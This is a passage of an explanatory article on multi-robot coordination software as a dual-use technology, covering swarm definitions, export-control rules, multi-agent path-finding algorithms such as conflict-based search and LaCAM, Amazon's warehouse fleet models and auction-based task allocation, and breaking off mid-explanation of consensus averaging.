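# Multi-robot coordination software as a dual-use technology

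## What multi-robot coordination software is

Multi-robot coordination software assigns tasks to robots, plans their movements and keeps them from hindering one another. Warehouse operators use it to route mobile robots between shelves, entertainment companies use it to fly drones in formation, and survey and rescue teams use it to search more ground than one machine can cover. Armed forces now buy, adapt and write such software too. Whether and at what point governments can control who obtains it depends a good deal on what the software is and where it fits in a working system.

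### One survey, layer by layer

Suppose a rescue service sends ten drones to photograph flood damage in a town. One person supervises them from a ground control station, the computer and radio used to plan and monitor robots' work. Traditionally, she would plot waypoints, the coordinates a drone flies through, for each drone. Newer interfaces reduce this work. In the search-and-rescue system described in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), software assigns each drone part of the search area, and the operator can reassign areas or fly a single drone by hand. The building-inspection interface in *FleetScape* (2026) gives her a status board with alerts and a way to recall every drone at once. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), by Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, the operator gives one ordinary sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, and a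 language model picks the points to visit on a map.

Below the interface comes task allocation: deciding which robot takes which job. The rule that Sautenkov and colleagues use is simple enough to follow by hand. All the drones start and land at one base, and the mission ends when the last one returns, so the software tries to keep the longest route short. It takes the waypoints farthest first and gives each to the drone whose round trip stays shortest after the addition. Each drone then flies from point to nearest remaining point. The flight time of the mission is

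$$T_{\text{flight}} = \max_{k} \frac{L_k}{v}$$

where $L_k$ is the length of drone $k$'s route and $v$ is the cruise speed. Nine drones that finish in twelve minutes save nothing if the tenth needs twenty. Working systems add further conditions. The farm-survey design in *Architecture for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles based Autonomous Precision Agriculture Systems* (2026) compares each drone's battery with a threshold before assigning anything, and a drone below the threshold waits.

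Path planning turns the list of points into routes that keep the vehicles apart. Its core formal problem, multi-agent path finding, is to find routes on which no two robots are in the same place, or swap places, at the same time. Ten drones over a town can often avoid each other by flying at different heights, which isn't an option for several hundred robots on one warehouse floor.

A communication layer sends commands to the drones and returns their positions and battery levels. Many drones use a message format called MAVLink. The rescue platform in *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) uses it to link a ground control station to vehicles running ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. The autopilot is the bottom layer, the hardware and software that keep a single vehicle stable and carry out movement commands. It needs no data about the other nine drones to do this.

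Software that allocates tasks or plans paths for several vehicles is coordination software by any definition. The interface and the communication layer are only partly coordination software. A fleet status board or a message in which drones exchange positions serves the group, while a map display or a radio link would be just as useful for a single drone. The autopilot is not coordination software, although coordination code may run on the same onboard computer. These distinctions are less clear in commercial products, because a fleet manager, the central program that assigns jobs and routes to robots and tracks their state, usually combines several layers.

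The coordination layer can be small. In an early prototype, Sautenkov and colleagues had language models write the dispatch code, but one model rescaled the coordinates without flagging the change, which shifted every route. They then moved route allocation into a fixed tool that the model can call but not change. The resulting coordination layer was a short piece of ordinary code that worked the same way with three commercial models.

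### Central planners, scripts and swarms

The ten drones could take their instructions from a central fleet manager, a single program that collects the state of every vehicle, plans for the group and sends each drone its orders. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, point to warehouse systems that route hundreds of robots this way. A central planner can weigh one robot's delay against the benefit to the rest. But it must keep running, stay in contact with every robot and have enough computing power to plan for all of them (*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, 2025).

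In a scripted formation, coordination software computes every drone's path before take-off, and each drone then follows its own path without needing to make decisions in flight. Most drone light shows work this way. Intel's show for the 2018 Winter Olympics set a record with 1,218 drones. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that these drones had no decision-making autonomy.

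In a decentralised swarm, each robot runs its own copy of the rules and acts on what it senses nearby or what its neighbours transmit. No single failure stops the group, and according to *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), limiting each robot's interactions to its neighbourhood keeps its information load manageable as the group grows. Zhou and Hunt say that decentralised swarms are less efficient overall and lack the formal verification that industrial certifiers want. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025) found no reported commercial or industrial deployment of a decentralised robot swarm up to June 2025, so customers seem to have weighed these trade-offs and chosen central planners.

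Zhou and Hunt doubt that the division will last. They propose systems that plan centrally while links are good and switch to swarming under local rules when central planning becomes too slow or the links fail. The switch can happen region by region. If three of the flood drones pass behind a hill and lose the base station, they might swarm for a few minutes, coordinating among themselves, and rejoin the central plan when the link returns.

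### What counts as a swarm

The US Munitions List, which sets out the military items under export control, already includes drone control systems with "swarming capability" (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), but researchers and officials have not agreed on what a swarm is.

Some of the disagreement is about the minimum number of robots. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) covers groups of three to thousands of drones that work together with little human attention. It includes predefined flight paths and control from a ground station among the possible methods, so a light show and the flood survey both qualify. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that experts put the minimum at between two and 40 robots, but set none themselves. Their working definition requires robots to coordinate their actions to work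 collectively towards a goal. By that definition, they doubt that the Intel show was "true" swarming, because drones on pre-planned paths may be unaware of one another.

Vega and Nowzari (2025) set stricter conditions in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*. They require several agents, similar to one another, that produce a recognisable group behaviour, sense and act for themselves, interact locally and have no leader. A flock of starlings meets all six conditions, but a drone show does not, because its drones rely on central control and don't choose their own actions. Only four of the 13 published works they compared include all six conditions.

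Haider and Schmidt (2022), in *Defining the Swarm*, take nearly the opposite course. Writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military centre linked to NATO, they start from the fact that an observer cannot tell whether coordinated movement comes from collective intelligence or from some other means of control. They therefore propose a general definition that covers only what is visible, a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective, and leave autonomy to narrower sub-terms. A defender facing the group, they argue, cares about its numbers and behaviour, while a developer cares about how the autonomy works.

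Vega and Nowzari accept the same fact about observers but draw the other conclusion. They imagine six dots moving evenly around a circle. The dots might be fixed to one turning wheel, separate objects carried by a current, robots that turn one way when another robot is in view and the other way when none is, or robots instructed to form a circle. Vega and Nowzari count only the robots with the simple turning rule as a swarm, although no recording of the dots' positions could distinguish them from the other three cases.

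This is a practical problem for anyone drafting a rule. A threshold of three drones would cover a small light-show company but not a closely coordinated pair. A definition based on visible behaviour suits an air-defence officer, but a licensing official has to examine files and data sheets before anything has flown. The official could look at the internal design instead, but that requires access to the code and the skill to read it. A system of the kind Zhou and Hunt propose would also count as a swarm in one mode and an ordinary fleet in the other, even though the files and hardware are the same. A rule based on capability would classify the system the same way in both modes, but it would also cover warehouse software that has a local fallback for traffic jams.

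A swarm, in the sense that best fits both the engineering and the law, is a group of robots that adjust to one another through shared information or local sensing. Using many robots at once does not by itself make them a swarm.

### What coordination adds, and what it leaves to others

The most obvious gain is needing fewer people to operate the drones. In simulations by Sautenkov and colleagues, a mission needed only one typed sentence from the operator, whether it used one drone or five. But missions returned a median of 37 images each for the operator to check, and in the wildfire scenario, typically little more than half of them showed the fire. The study involved no human operators, so it remains unknown how many drones one person could supervise with the software. The law also limits the gain. According to GAO, US rules as of 2023 did not let one person operate several drones at once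 without a waiver.

Coverage improves too, by an amount that depends on the job. Over 30 simulated maps, Sautenkov and colleagues found that average flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five. Their fitted law for $N$ drones is

$$T(N) \approx 332 + \frac{174}{N} \text{ seconds}$$

The fixed 332 seconds reflect the trip out and back, which every drone must make however the points are divided, so adding drones could never make the mission much more than one and a half times as fast. If the law held for ten drones, the second five would save about 17 seconds. Coordination saves time in proportion to the share of the work that the robots can split. The drones in this mission visited only selected buildings, but a flood survey has to photograph everything. In the same study, the calculated time for complete coverage in parallel strips falls from 2,432 seconds with one drone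 to 719 with five, more than a threefold gain.

A coordinated group can also tolerate losses. If one flood drone fails, the fleet manager can give its unvisited points to the others. Losing the fleet manager is more serious, and decentralised designs are meant to remove that weakness. The evidence that they do is weaker than their reputation suggests, since *Towards applied swarm robotics* finds that researchers often assume fault tolerance instead of verifying it.

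Coordination software does not supply a vehicle, payload, battery or camera. The farm software can keep a drone with a low battery on the ground, but it cannot make the battery last longer. Good routing also cannot make up for poor sensing. Sautenkov and colleagues' drones missed the incident in 11 of 255 missions, and in six of those a drone flew directly over it but the onboard recognition model did not detect it. Hardware limits laboratory swarms too. In experiments on gathering objects, the robots typically carry no real objects because the cheap platforms cannot handle them. A rescue service, army or gang that downloads coordination code still has to get everything else, and a seller or government might block any of those purchases.

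### Dual-use and the vocabulary of export control

Dual-use has a narrow meaning and a broad one. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, explain that specialists in arms and export control apply the term to technology with both civilian and military uses. Wider debates extend it to anything with a good primary purpose and a potentially harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. The narrow meaning matters for export law, but it does not cover criminal uses such as smuggling by drone, so those need separate mention. Coordination software easily fits the narrow meaning. For example, Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes STEADFAST, a Dutch research project that develops teamwork between people and drone swarms for both soldiers and first responders.

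Export control laws require government permission before certain goods, software or knowledge leave the country. If the maker of the flood-survey system wants to sell it abroad, the company first checks the control list, which sets out the goods, software and technology that need an export licence. Entries often depend on measurable properties. The US Commerce Department revised one entry for non-military drones in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. The entry covers drones designed to fly beyond the operator's unaided sight if they can stay up for an hour or more, or if they can stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour and can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. Coordination is not one of the criteria, so the entry doesn't cover ten drones with 25-minute batteries, however well they work as a group, although a different entry might cover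 the software.

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export, and whether the company needs one depends on both the item and the destination. The January 2026 revision removed the licence requirement for exporting the drones with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their control lists. It also allowed exports of certain cargo and crop-spraying drones to a set of partners and allies under a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. The department expected the revision to reduce licence applications by about 30 a year.

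An item that isn't on a control list can still need a licence. End-use control, also called the catch-all, applies when the concern is the buyer or the intended use, for instance when the seller learns that a supposed rescue agency is buying for a missile programme. It can cover ordinary commercial software, but it depends heavily on what the seller knows or what officials tell the seller.

Software and know-how also cross borders without going through customs. The company can export its fleet manager by e-mailing the code, letting a foreign customer download it or, in some circumstances, teaching a foreign engineer how it works. The US Munitions List therefore controls technical data and services directly related to its items, as well as the items themselves.

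The published-information exclusion, by contrast, leaves information or code already available to the public largely outside export control. If the company built its fleet manager on an open-source planner, the public planner stays largely uncontrolled, but the company's private additions may be controlled. Foreign availability is the extent to which a buyer refused in one country can get an equivalent from another. It exempts nothing by itself, but it does influence governments. The Commerce Department cited broad foreign availability when it relaxed the rule for drones with less than an hour's endurance.

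## Planning paths for a fleet

A buyer who cannot get one company's fleet manager may be able to build a substitute from published methods. How much those methods help depends on how much of a working system is general mathematics rather than engineering for one site. Path planning is a good case for examining that split, because researchers publish their algorithms and test results in detail, and warehouse companies run the same kind of planning on thousands of machines.

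### The textbook problem

Papers on multi-agent path finding used to rest on different assumptions, sometimes without stating them. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, proposed a common vocabulary. In their classical version of the problem, a graph stands for the floor. Its vertices are the places where a robot can stand, and its edges are the possible moves between neighbouring places. Each robot has a start vertex and a goal vertex. Time advances in equal steps, and in each step a robot either waits or moves along one edge. If $\pi_i[x]$ is the position of robot $i$ after $x$ steps, then robots $i$ and $j$ have a vertex conflict when

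$$\pi_i[x] = \pi_j[x]$$

and a swapping conflict when

$$\pi_i[x+1] = \pi_j[x] \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_j[x+1] = \pi_i[x]$$

A plan is valid if it contains no forbidden conflicts. Most search-based planners forbid both of these conflicts but let a robot enter a cell in the same step that another robot leaves it. Some researchers forbid that too.

Two measures of cost are in common use. The sum of costs adds up the arrival times of all $k$ robots, while the makespan is the arrival time of the last one:

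$$\text{sum of costs} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\pi_i| \qquad\qquad \text{makespan} = \max_{1 \le i \le k} |\pi_i|$$

Suppose one plan brings nine robots to their goals in 10 steps and the tenth in 30, while another brings all ten to their goals in 15. The first plan has the lower sum of arrival times, 120 steps against 150, but its makespan, the time until the last robot arrives, is twice as long. The first plan would probably be better for a warehouse with a steady flow of orders, but the second is better for a flood survey that ends only when the last drone lands.

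In the classical problem, each robot makes a single trip. A warehouse robot gets a new goal soon after it reaches the old one, so its software must solve a series of these problems on the same graph. *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026) describes nine variants of the problem, including one for pickup and delivery and one for trains, which occupy several vertices at once.

### Why planners do not search every arrangement

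A single robot on a floor of 100 cells can be in 100 places, and a computer finds its shortest route almost instantly. The obvious way to plan for ten robots is to treat them as one large machine and search through all their joint arrangements. The number of ways to place ten distinct robots in 100 cells, one to a cell, is

$$100 \times 99 \times \cdots \times 91 \approx 6.3 \times 10^{19}$$

Listing all the arrangements at a billion a second would take about 2,000 years. At each step, a robot on a square grid can wait or move in one of four directions, so ten robots have up to $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, joint moves from any one arrangement.

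Better programming helps only up to a point. The classical problem is NP-hard to solve optimally, as *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* notes, so no known method finds the optimal plan for every instance without its running time growing explosively on some of them. But many real instances are easier, and a customer who will accept a somewhat longer plan can use much faster methods.

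### Conflict-based search on nine cells

Conflict-based search, which Guni Sharon and colleagues developed, plans for each robot as if the others were absent, then checks for collisions and repairs them one at a time. It finds an optimal plan without directly searching the combined positions of all the robots.

On a three-by-three grid, a red robot has to cross from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side, and a blue robot from the middle of the bottom to the middle of the top. Alone, each needs two moves, straight through the centre. The search begins with these two routes, which total four moves. It then checks them step by step and finds that both robots are in the centre at time 1.

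In any valid plan, at least one of the two robots must be outside the centre at time 1. The search therefore splits into two branches, one that bans red from the centre at that time and one that bans blue. Each branch replans only the newly banned robot. Red's fastest allowed route is to wait one step and then cross, because driving around the edge would take four moves.

| Time | Red, first route | Blue, first route | Red, after the ban |
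|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | bottom | left |
| 1 | centre | centre | left |
| 2 | right | top | centre |
| 3 | right | top | right |

Red now arrives at time 3 and blue at time 2, for a total of 5. The branch that bans blue is a mirror image, with the same total. The search always examines the open branch with the lowest total next, so it picks either one, finds no further conflict and stops. A total of 4 would require both robots to take their direct routes, which collide, so no valid plan has a total below 5. The makespan is 3 in both branches.

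The size of the search depends on the number of conflicts it must resolve, and only indirectly on the number of possible arrangements. This keeps the search much smaller on a sparse floor. On a crowded floor, each repair tends to cause another collision, and since every conflict splits a branch in two, twenty conflicts in a row can produce about a million branches. Bounded-suboptimal versions of the method save time by accepting any plan within a chosen percentage of the optimum.

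The five-step solution is also fragile. Red enters the centre just as blue leaves it, so if blue stalls there for one step, they collide. Stern and colleagues describe a stricter requirement, $k$-robustness, under which a plan must stay free of conflicts even if robots run up to $k$ steps late. For $k=1$ on these nine cells, red has to wait two steps instead of one, which raises the total to 6. Allowing for a one-step delay therefore adds one step, the same number that avoiding the original collision added.

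### Giving up the cheapest plan

Prioritised planning is an older and simpler approach. The software ranks the robots, plans the first one's route, and then plans each later robot's route around those already fixed. On the nine-cell grid this also gives a total of 5. However, it can fail to find a plan when one exists. Suppose two robots must swap ends in a corridor of three cells, with a side bay next to the middle cell. They can do this if one pulls into the bay while the other passes. But the software gives the top-ranked robot its shortest route, which is straight ahead, and the other robot cannot reach the bay in time.

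Priority inheritance with backtracking, or PIBT, reduces this problem by planning only one step at a time. When a high-priority robot needs an occupied cell, the robot there temporarily inherits its priority and has to find another cell to move to. Solvers of this type handle thousands of robots, according to *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (2026), but they are incomplete, meaning they may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

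LaCAM, short for lazy constraints addition search, builds on PIBT and can recover when PIBT gets stuck. Keisuke Okumura designed it to find plans while examining very few of the enormous number of possible fleet arrangements. According to *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026), LaCAM calls PIBT to produce one plausible next arrangement of the whole fleet, then continues from there. When PIBT gets stuck, LaCAM adds a constraint, such as requiring a particular robot to be in a particular cell at the next step, and tries again. It adds these constraints only as needed, but they would eventually cover every possible next arrangement. LaCAM is therefore complete, meaning that it finds a plan if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. A later version, LaCAM*, uses any remaining time to look for better plans and, given enough time, converges on an optimal one.

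*Local Guidance for Configuration-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) reports tests on 644 instances across 32 grids, with between 200 and 1,000 robots. Solvers based on LaCAM found a valid plan for every instance within a 30-second limit. LNS2, a different kind of solver that starts from a plan with collisions and repairs it piece by piece, failed on one of the maps with 800 and 1,000 robots. *A Lightweight Traffic Map for Efficient Anytime LaCAM* (2026) reports tests with up to 2,000 robots, also with 30 seconds per run. LaCAM* typically finds a first plan well before the time limit and spends the remaining time improving it.

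*Goal-Branching LaCAM* reports that both versions of LaCAM can still struggle on crowded maps with dead-end corridors. PIBT often deadlocks there, so LaCAM has to try constraints one robot at a time with little guidance. The paper proposes giving the blocking robots temporary goals elsewhere, which is roughly what a person would do in the corridor with the side bay.

All these tests use simplified robots that move one cell per step and stop instantly, but a loaded vehicle at speed needs room to brake. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* adapts LaCAM by planning each vehicle's route several steps ahead, along with a path on which it could stop. If a higher-priority vehicle's route crosses another's stopping path, the software plans the other vehicle next. The adaptation changes only the part of LaCAM that generates the next arrangement, leaving the upper level of search intact.

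### Amazon's warehouse fleet

Amazon entered the field in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, whose low, flat robots drove under shelves and carried them to workers. In mid-2025 Amazon announced its one millionth robot and said its network had more than 300 facilities. The total was still just over a million in October 2026, and most of the machines moved goods, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a report by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 on Ars Technica's interview with Scott Dresser of Amazon Robotics. Robotic arms that pick up items or packages numbered in the thousands.

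A million robots spread over 300 sites come to about 3,300 per site, and each floor is a separate path-finding problem. Joey Durham, a science manager at Amazon Robotics, writes of simulating "a couple thousand robots" in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* (2025). Published solvers already handle about as many robots as an Amazon floor holds. *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon's technical paper, reports that academic methods achieve strong results on abstract robots but struggle to scale once the model includes realistic dynamics and physical constraints.

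Amazon also sets up the floor to simplify path planning. Central planning software gives Hercules, the main shelf-carrying robot, its overall direction, but the robot makes some decisions about its own movement. It finds its position by reading a grid of coded markers on the floor. Amazon says only authorised specialists may enter the area where it works. A newer model, Proteus, moves among employees in open areas and uses sensors to avoid obstacles in front of it.

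DeepFleet is a family of four models that Amazon trained to predict where its robots will go. A trained model can estimate this quickly. Amazon writes the robots' software, so it could in principle simulate them instead, but Durham explains that a simulation faster than real time would need too much computing power, because the fleet already uses all the available computation time to improve its plans. The most accurate of the four models predicts the next action of one robot at a time, using data on that robot, its 30 nearest neighbours, and the surrounding cells and objects. Amazon trained it on about five million robot-hours of warehouse data.

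For the test, Amazon held back seven days of data from seven floors and had each model predict 60 seconds of traffic at a time. The robot-by-robot model's predicted tracks lay 8.68 metres from the real ones on average, after alignment for timing. It did much better on congestion. *DeepFleet* measures this as the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{t_{\text{total}} - t_{\text{free flow}}}{t_{\text{total}}}$$

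If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, its delay is 20 percent. The model's relative error in predicting delay was 3.4 percent, so for this trip an error of that size would mean a prediction of about 19.3 or 20.7 percent. A larger model that treated the floor as an image had a relative error of 187 percent. The first model is therefore much more useful for predicting congestion than for predicting where a particular robot will be in a minute.

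Amazon said at the launch that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. Two months later, Durham wrote that it could already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, raising efficiency by 10 percent. But the same article ends by describing congestion forecasts as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The technical paper measures only predictions and describes applications as still to come. Neither the announcement nor Durham's article gives a baseline, a list of sites or a measurement period. The 10 percent is Amazon's own figure, and it is hard to tell from the published record whether it came from working warehouses, a trial or a projection.

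Problems with other machines also affect coordination. 虎嗅网 reports that Amazon's Vulcan arm succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to take an item off a shelf in early 2025. About 19 percent of requests went to a person without an attempt because the arm's own planning failed. Each such request can send a whole shelf on another trip across the floor, which no path planner can prevent.

### Common interfaces for mixed fleets

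Amazon builds its own robots and the software that directs them. Most companies buy vehicles from several manufacturers, each with its own control system, and when two of these systems run on one floor, neither has data on the other's traffic.

VDA 5050 is an attempt to solve this with a shared message format. The German car industry association (VDA) and the machinery association VDMA publish it jointly. According to VDA (2025), it covers the exchange of order and status data between a central control system and automated vehicles. The fleet manager sends a vehicle its route, and the vehicle reports its position and condition. The fleet manager's maker decides how the software works out the route. IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical work, notes in *What is the VDA 5050?* that suppliers can still use their proprietary features.

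The standard was first designed for vehicles on fixed tracks and has since been extended to vehicles that move more freely. VDA's *Mobile robots for internal material transport* (2024) announced that version 2.1.0 added corridors, which give a vehicle some room to choose its own path. Version 3.0 is the first to take account of key characteristics of freely navigating robots, and VDA (2026) has released it as open source. Reaching agreement took three years of work and 32 on-site workshops, according to Kuehn's *VDA 5050 3.0.0 Is Here* (2026). In March 2026, BlueBotics' *VDA 5050 Explained* judged that the standard had matured but did not yet let every compliant vehicle work under one fleet manager. BlueBotics has an interest in saying this because it sells a competing system for vehicles that use its own navigation technology, but it also has direct experience of the problem.

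Open-RMF supplies working software as well as an interface. Singapore's health ministry funded the project from 2018 so that robots from different vendors could share hospital corridors, doors and lifts without deadlocking. The *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap* says organisations have since piloted or deployed it in hospitals, airports, malls, hotels and libraries, but gives no fleet sizes or measured gains. The planned new version has separate modules for traffic planning, task planning, execution and monitoring, and users can replace any of them with another open or proprietary program. The developers also plan to connect it to VDA 5050.

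### What survives outside the warehouse

Warehouse planning works well because the owner controls the site. The planning software has an accurate map and the position of every robot, its commands reach the robots, and nothing on the floor moves outside the plan. Outdoors, these conditions weaken to different degrees.

The map matters less for drones, since most of the air is empty. Planning is much harder for ground robots in a flooded town, because debris may block a street that the graph still shows as open. The software can replan once a robot finds the obstacle, but it can no longer guarantee in advance that the route exists.

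The less accurate the position data, the farther apart the planner has to keep vehicles. A robot that reads floor markers can work in cells not much larger than itself, but ordinary satellite positioning is accurate only to a few metres. If the spacing grows from one metre to five, the same area holds one twenty-fifth as many vehicles on one level. Correction signals from a ground station can restore the precision, but they depend on another radio link.

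Communication links fail even indoors. Engineers who moved Open-RMF from simulation to real buildings found new limits in the space, the network and the building's infrastructure, according to ROSCon's *Scaling Open RMF from a Test Bench → Lab → Controlled Environment → Production*. A planner can treat radio contact as another constraint. Stern and colleagues mention requiring each robot to stay in communication with a set of neighbours, which keeps the group together but excludes many routes. The alternative is the local fallback that Zhou and Hunt propose.

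The textbook problem assumes that every moving thing is part of the plan and follows it, and of the problem's assumptions this one leaves the least room for exceptions. Open-RMF's designers already expect exceptions in ordinary buildings. Their roadmap provides for robots that the system can reroute, robots that it can only pause and restart, and "stubborn" robots that share their intended route but accept no commands. The system can still plan around a stubborn robot because the robot shares its route. Pedestrians don't announce where they are going, though most try to avoid collisions.

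A $k$-robust plan tolerates delays of up to $k$ steps, and other methods keep the chance of a conflict below a set limit when the probability of delays is known. Both treat disturbances as unintentional, like bad weather. An opponent can cause longer delays than the plan allows for, and can change tactics once the planner adapts. The opponent may also interfere with radio links and satellite signals, so that several assumptions fail together. The theorems about completeness and optimality still hold for the graph, but they are much less useful for predicting what will happen on the ground.

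Path finding still has uses in such a setting. Any group with many vehicles must keep them from colliding, especially where they crowd together to charge, load or land. Those places are often under the group's own control and much like a warehouse. Path finding probably transfers most directly to depots and landing areas, and least directly to places where people resist the vehicles' movement.

### The general part and the local part

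The algorithms are easy to reuse. Researchers built the traffic-map version of LaCAM* on Okumura's original code, and *Symbolic Planning and Multi-Agent Path Finding in Extremely Dense Environments* (2025) applies LaCAM to rearranging blocks in tightly packed storage. These methods need only a graph, a set of starts and a set of goals, regardless of what the robots carry or who owns them. Much of the supporting software is also public. ROS Index lists *rmf_demos_fleet_adapter*, example code that connects Open-RMF to a robot fleet, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it.

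The local part of the work is larger and harder to reuse elsewhere. Someone has to draw the graph, mark the one-way aisles, measure how fast each vehicle brakes when loaded, connect the lifts and doors, and find out where the wireless network drops out. The last stage of the Open-RMF engineers' testing includes fire-alarm evacuations and scheduled maintenance, with staff walking about. DeepFleet is local because of its training data. Amazon has published the designs of its four models, so a competent team could build something similar, but the models learned from robots that turn at right angles on mapped floors, and only Amazon has its billions of hours of navigation data.

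If a government blocked the sale of a commercial fleet manager, the buyer would therefore lose mainly the finished product, the vendor's support and the months of integration work behind them. That would hurt someone who wants to run a warehouse more than someone who wants to run vehicles in open country, who would have to redo most of the integration anyway and could use planning methods that are already published.

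## Dividing tasks and moving as a group

A path planner needs a list of goals, one for each robot. A central program can assign the goals, as in the flood survey, or the robots can divide them among themselves by exchanging bids over the radio. Once they are moving, robots can stay together and out of each other's way by reacting to their neighbours. As with path planning, implementing the published rules is easier than setting their parameters and coping with late or lost messages and uncertain positions.

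### Bidding for sites

In a robot auction, robots bid their estimates of the effort or benefit of a task, such as the extra distance a drone would fly to photograph one more building, and the best bid wins. According to the survey *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022), some designs have an auctioneer that receives the bids and allocates the tasks, while in others the robots determine the winner jointly. An auctioneer that also monitors the work gives some protection if a robot fails. The simplest auctions allocate one task at a time, so each task requires a new round of messages.

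The consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) presented in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, needs no auctioneer and lets each robot claim several tasks at once. Each robot $i$ keeps a route $p_i$, a bundle that lists the same tasks in the order in which it claimed them, and a table of the highest known bid on every task and who made it. In the first phase, the robot tries inserting each unclaimed task $j$ at every position $n$ in its route. Its bid is the best improvement it can get in its total score $S_i$:

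$$c_{ij} = \max_n S_i(p_i \oplus_n j) - S_i(p_i)$$

Here $p_i \oplus_n j$ is the route with task $j$ inserted at position $n$. The robot considers only the tasks where its bid beats the one in its table, and claims the task for which its own bid is highest. It then repeats the calculation for the longer route.

In the second phase, neighbouring robots exchange tables and keep the higher bid for each task. A robot that loses a task drops it and every task it claimed afterwards, because it calculated those later bids for a route that included the lost task. The two phases alternate until the tables stop changing.

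Suppose two drones have to photograph a clinic, a bridge and a school along one straight road. Their positions, in minutes of flight, are −5 for the clinic, 0 for drone A, 2 for the bridge, 6 for the school and 9 for drone B. Each site is worth 20 points minus the minute at which a drone reaches it. Drone A would reach the bridge at minute 2, so it bids 18. It would then reach the school at minute 6, so it bids 14. The clinic is 11 minutes back from there, so drone A would arrive at minute 17 and bids only 3. Drone B starts from the other end and bids 17 for the school, then 13 for the bridge and 6 for the clinic.

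| Site | A's first bid | B's first bid | A's second bid | B's second bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 18 | 13 | 18 | none | A |
| School | 14 | 17 | none | 17 | B |
| Clinic | 3 | 6 | 11 | 6 | A |

After the first exchange, A has lost the school, so it drops the school and the clinic. B has lost the bridge, so it drops the clinic too, although it had the better bid for the clinic. A can now plan to fly straight from the bridge to the clinic, arriving at minute 9, and bids 11. B bids 6 again and loses. Another exchange changes nothing, so the auction ends.

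The drones score 46 points, the most possible for any division of these sites, but they take the last photograph at minute 9. If A took only the clinic and B took the school and then the bridge, the survey would finish at minute 7 and score 45 points. The bids in this example reward early arrival on average, so a rescue service that cares about the finishing time would have to score them differently.

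Choi and colleagues proved that the robots end up with a conflict-free plan, provided a task never becomes more valuable to a robot because of the tasks it already holds. Real tasks often break this condition. For example, surveying two adjacent houses takes little more effort than surveying one. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes the bundle algorithm as a widely adopted baseline but criticises it for treating tasks as independent. It proposes that robots bid on groups of nearby tasks instead.

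### What lost bids cost

The two drones in the example exchanged every bid successfully and worked synchronously. This is seldom possible over radio networks, so researchers developed an asynchronous version, in which robots update their tables whenever a message arrives. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extended it to handle more of the problems of running in real time.

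Lott and Honary (2026) tested this version against other methods in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*. Four simulated robots had to divide ten sites on a 19-by-19 grid before moving. A plan counted as stable if it covered every site once and then stayed the same for a set number of message rounds. With perfect links, the asynchronous bundle algorithm reached a stable plan in 98 of 100 trials. When half the messages were lost, it found a complete plan without conflicts in 35 trials but kept it long enough to count as stable in only nine.

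Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials at every level of loss. In one, each robot solves the assignment problem for the whole team. All the robots start from the same data and follow the same fixed procedure, so they get the same answer without exchanging bids. Its perfect score therefore depends on the shared data, which the test supplied. In the other method, each robot predicts what its teammates will choose and uses messages to correct the predictions.

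Failing to agree matters less once the robots are moving, because they can reassign sites along the way. The team's longest route averaged 26.9 steps with the asynchronous bundle algorithm, about 10 percent more than the 24.5 steps with the best method, across 24 kinds of poor communication. A robot that misses a message may visit a site that a teammate has already covered, which in a flood survey would mean photographing the same roof twice. Even the best method averaged 1.35 such repeat visits per mission.

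Lott and Honary's simulation never dropped the messages that robots use to avoid collisions, so these results do not show that lossy links are safe.

### Agreement by averaging

Robots in an auction agree on the highest bid. To fly as a group, they often need to agree on an average instead, such as a common heading or speed. The standard method is called consensus. At each step, every robot moves its own value towards the values of its neighbours, the robots whose messages it receives:

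$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \varepsilon \sum_{j \in N_i} \big(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\big)$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of robot $i$'s neighbours and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. For example, three robots might start with the values 0, 3 and 9, with $\varepsilon = 1/3$. If they form a line, so that only the middle robot has two neighbours, their values are 1, 4 and 7 after one step and 2, 4 and 6 after two. If all three are neighbours of one another, they all reach 4 in a single step.

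The difference comes from the network, which a matrix called the Laplacian describes. Each diagonal entry is a robot's number of neighbours, and each pair of neighbours gets an entry of −1:

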